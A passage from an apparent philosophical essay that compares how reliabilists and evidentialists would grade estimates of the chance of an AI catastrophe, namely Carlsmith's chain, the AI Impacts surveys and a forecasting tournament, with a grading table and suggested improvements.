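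This test is much too easy to pass when risks are tiny. If half of a group said 0.38% and half said 3%, the floor would be only 0.00017, even though the second number is eight times the first. That difference has little effect on the Brier score, but it would matter a lot to people deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

Evidentialists treat a wide range of opinion as a warning that the evidence may not support a precise number, or that some people have misread it. But they first need to know whether those people have the same evidence. A range from 0% to 70% among people who have read different things is less worrying than the smaller gap between two groups that spent months exchanging arguments.

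Reliabilists disagree about whether responsiveness makes a method better. Dunn's calibration score doesn't reward it, but the full Brier score favours someone who raises her estimate in dangerous worlds and lowers it in safe ones. Evidentialists also value responsiveness, because a credence that fitted last year's evidence may not fit this year's.

Coherence also limits how people can plan to respond to new evidence. Suppose Ana expects to see the results of a test of whether people can control an AI system, and thinks the system is equally likely to pass or fail. If a failure would raise her credence in an AI catastrophe to 16% and a pass would lower it to 4%, her credence now must be 10%, the average of the two. If it is lower than that, she expects the test to raise it on average, so she should raise it now.

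The AI Impacts surveys may fall short here. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In later surveys that date moved to 2059, then 2047, then 2042. Experts who took account of all their evidence would not expect to keep revising in the same direction. But the pattern is only weak evidence of a fault, because three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way, and because the surveys reached different groups of people.

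The rise in the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, also exaggerates how much opinion changed. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people choose round numbers, so the median can double when a few of them move from 5% to 10%. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the new results appeared, so treating them as current opinion leaves out whatever researchers had learned since.

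### The grades

These grades rate how well the evidence behind each estimate indicates the chance of an AI catastrophe. "No grade" means that the position requires a record that does not exist.

| Estimate | Reliabilist with one relevant type | Reliabilist who requires many types | Evidentialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff's priors | Good if the type is starting from a base rate; no grade if it is starting from a remote comparison | No grade, because remote comparisons have no record | Fair as a starting point; poor as a final estimate, because they leave out evidence specific to AI |
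| Carlsmith's chain | No grade, because neither long chains nor the later steps have a record | No grade, for the same reason | Fair; readers can check each step, but the steps rest on judgement |
| AI Impacts survey | Disputed if the type is forecasting AI milestones; no grade if it is forecasting catastrophes | No grade, because the milestones tell us little about control | Poor; many respondents know little about AI safety, and some answers depend on wording |
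| Persuasion tournament | Good if the type is forecasting by superforecasters; weak if it is their forecasting of AI progress | Weak so far, because both groups underestimated AI progress, though on few independent outcomes | Fair; participants exchanged arguments, but at least one group may have misjudged them |

The many-types column contains no passing grades, because no method for estimating extinction has good records under all the important descriptions.

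People who hold any of the three positions can recommend the same improvements, so a researcher could make them without settling which position is right. Carlsmith's chain could cover more paths and show how its steps depend on one another. The survey team could ask each respondent for the reasoning behind her number, and the tournament's organizers could score people on conditional questions about control. Reliabilists expect these changes to reduce errors, while evidentialists think they would help people respond to more of what they know.

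A reader who has to choose a number now would proceed differently under each position. Someone who thinks the relevant type is "forecasts by people with the best general records" will prefer the superforecasters' 0.38%, while someone who thinks it is "forecasts by people who were less wrong about AI" will prefer the experts' 3%. An evidentialist would instead examine the two groups' arguments about what happens once AI systems outperform people.
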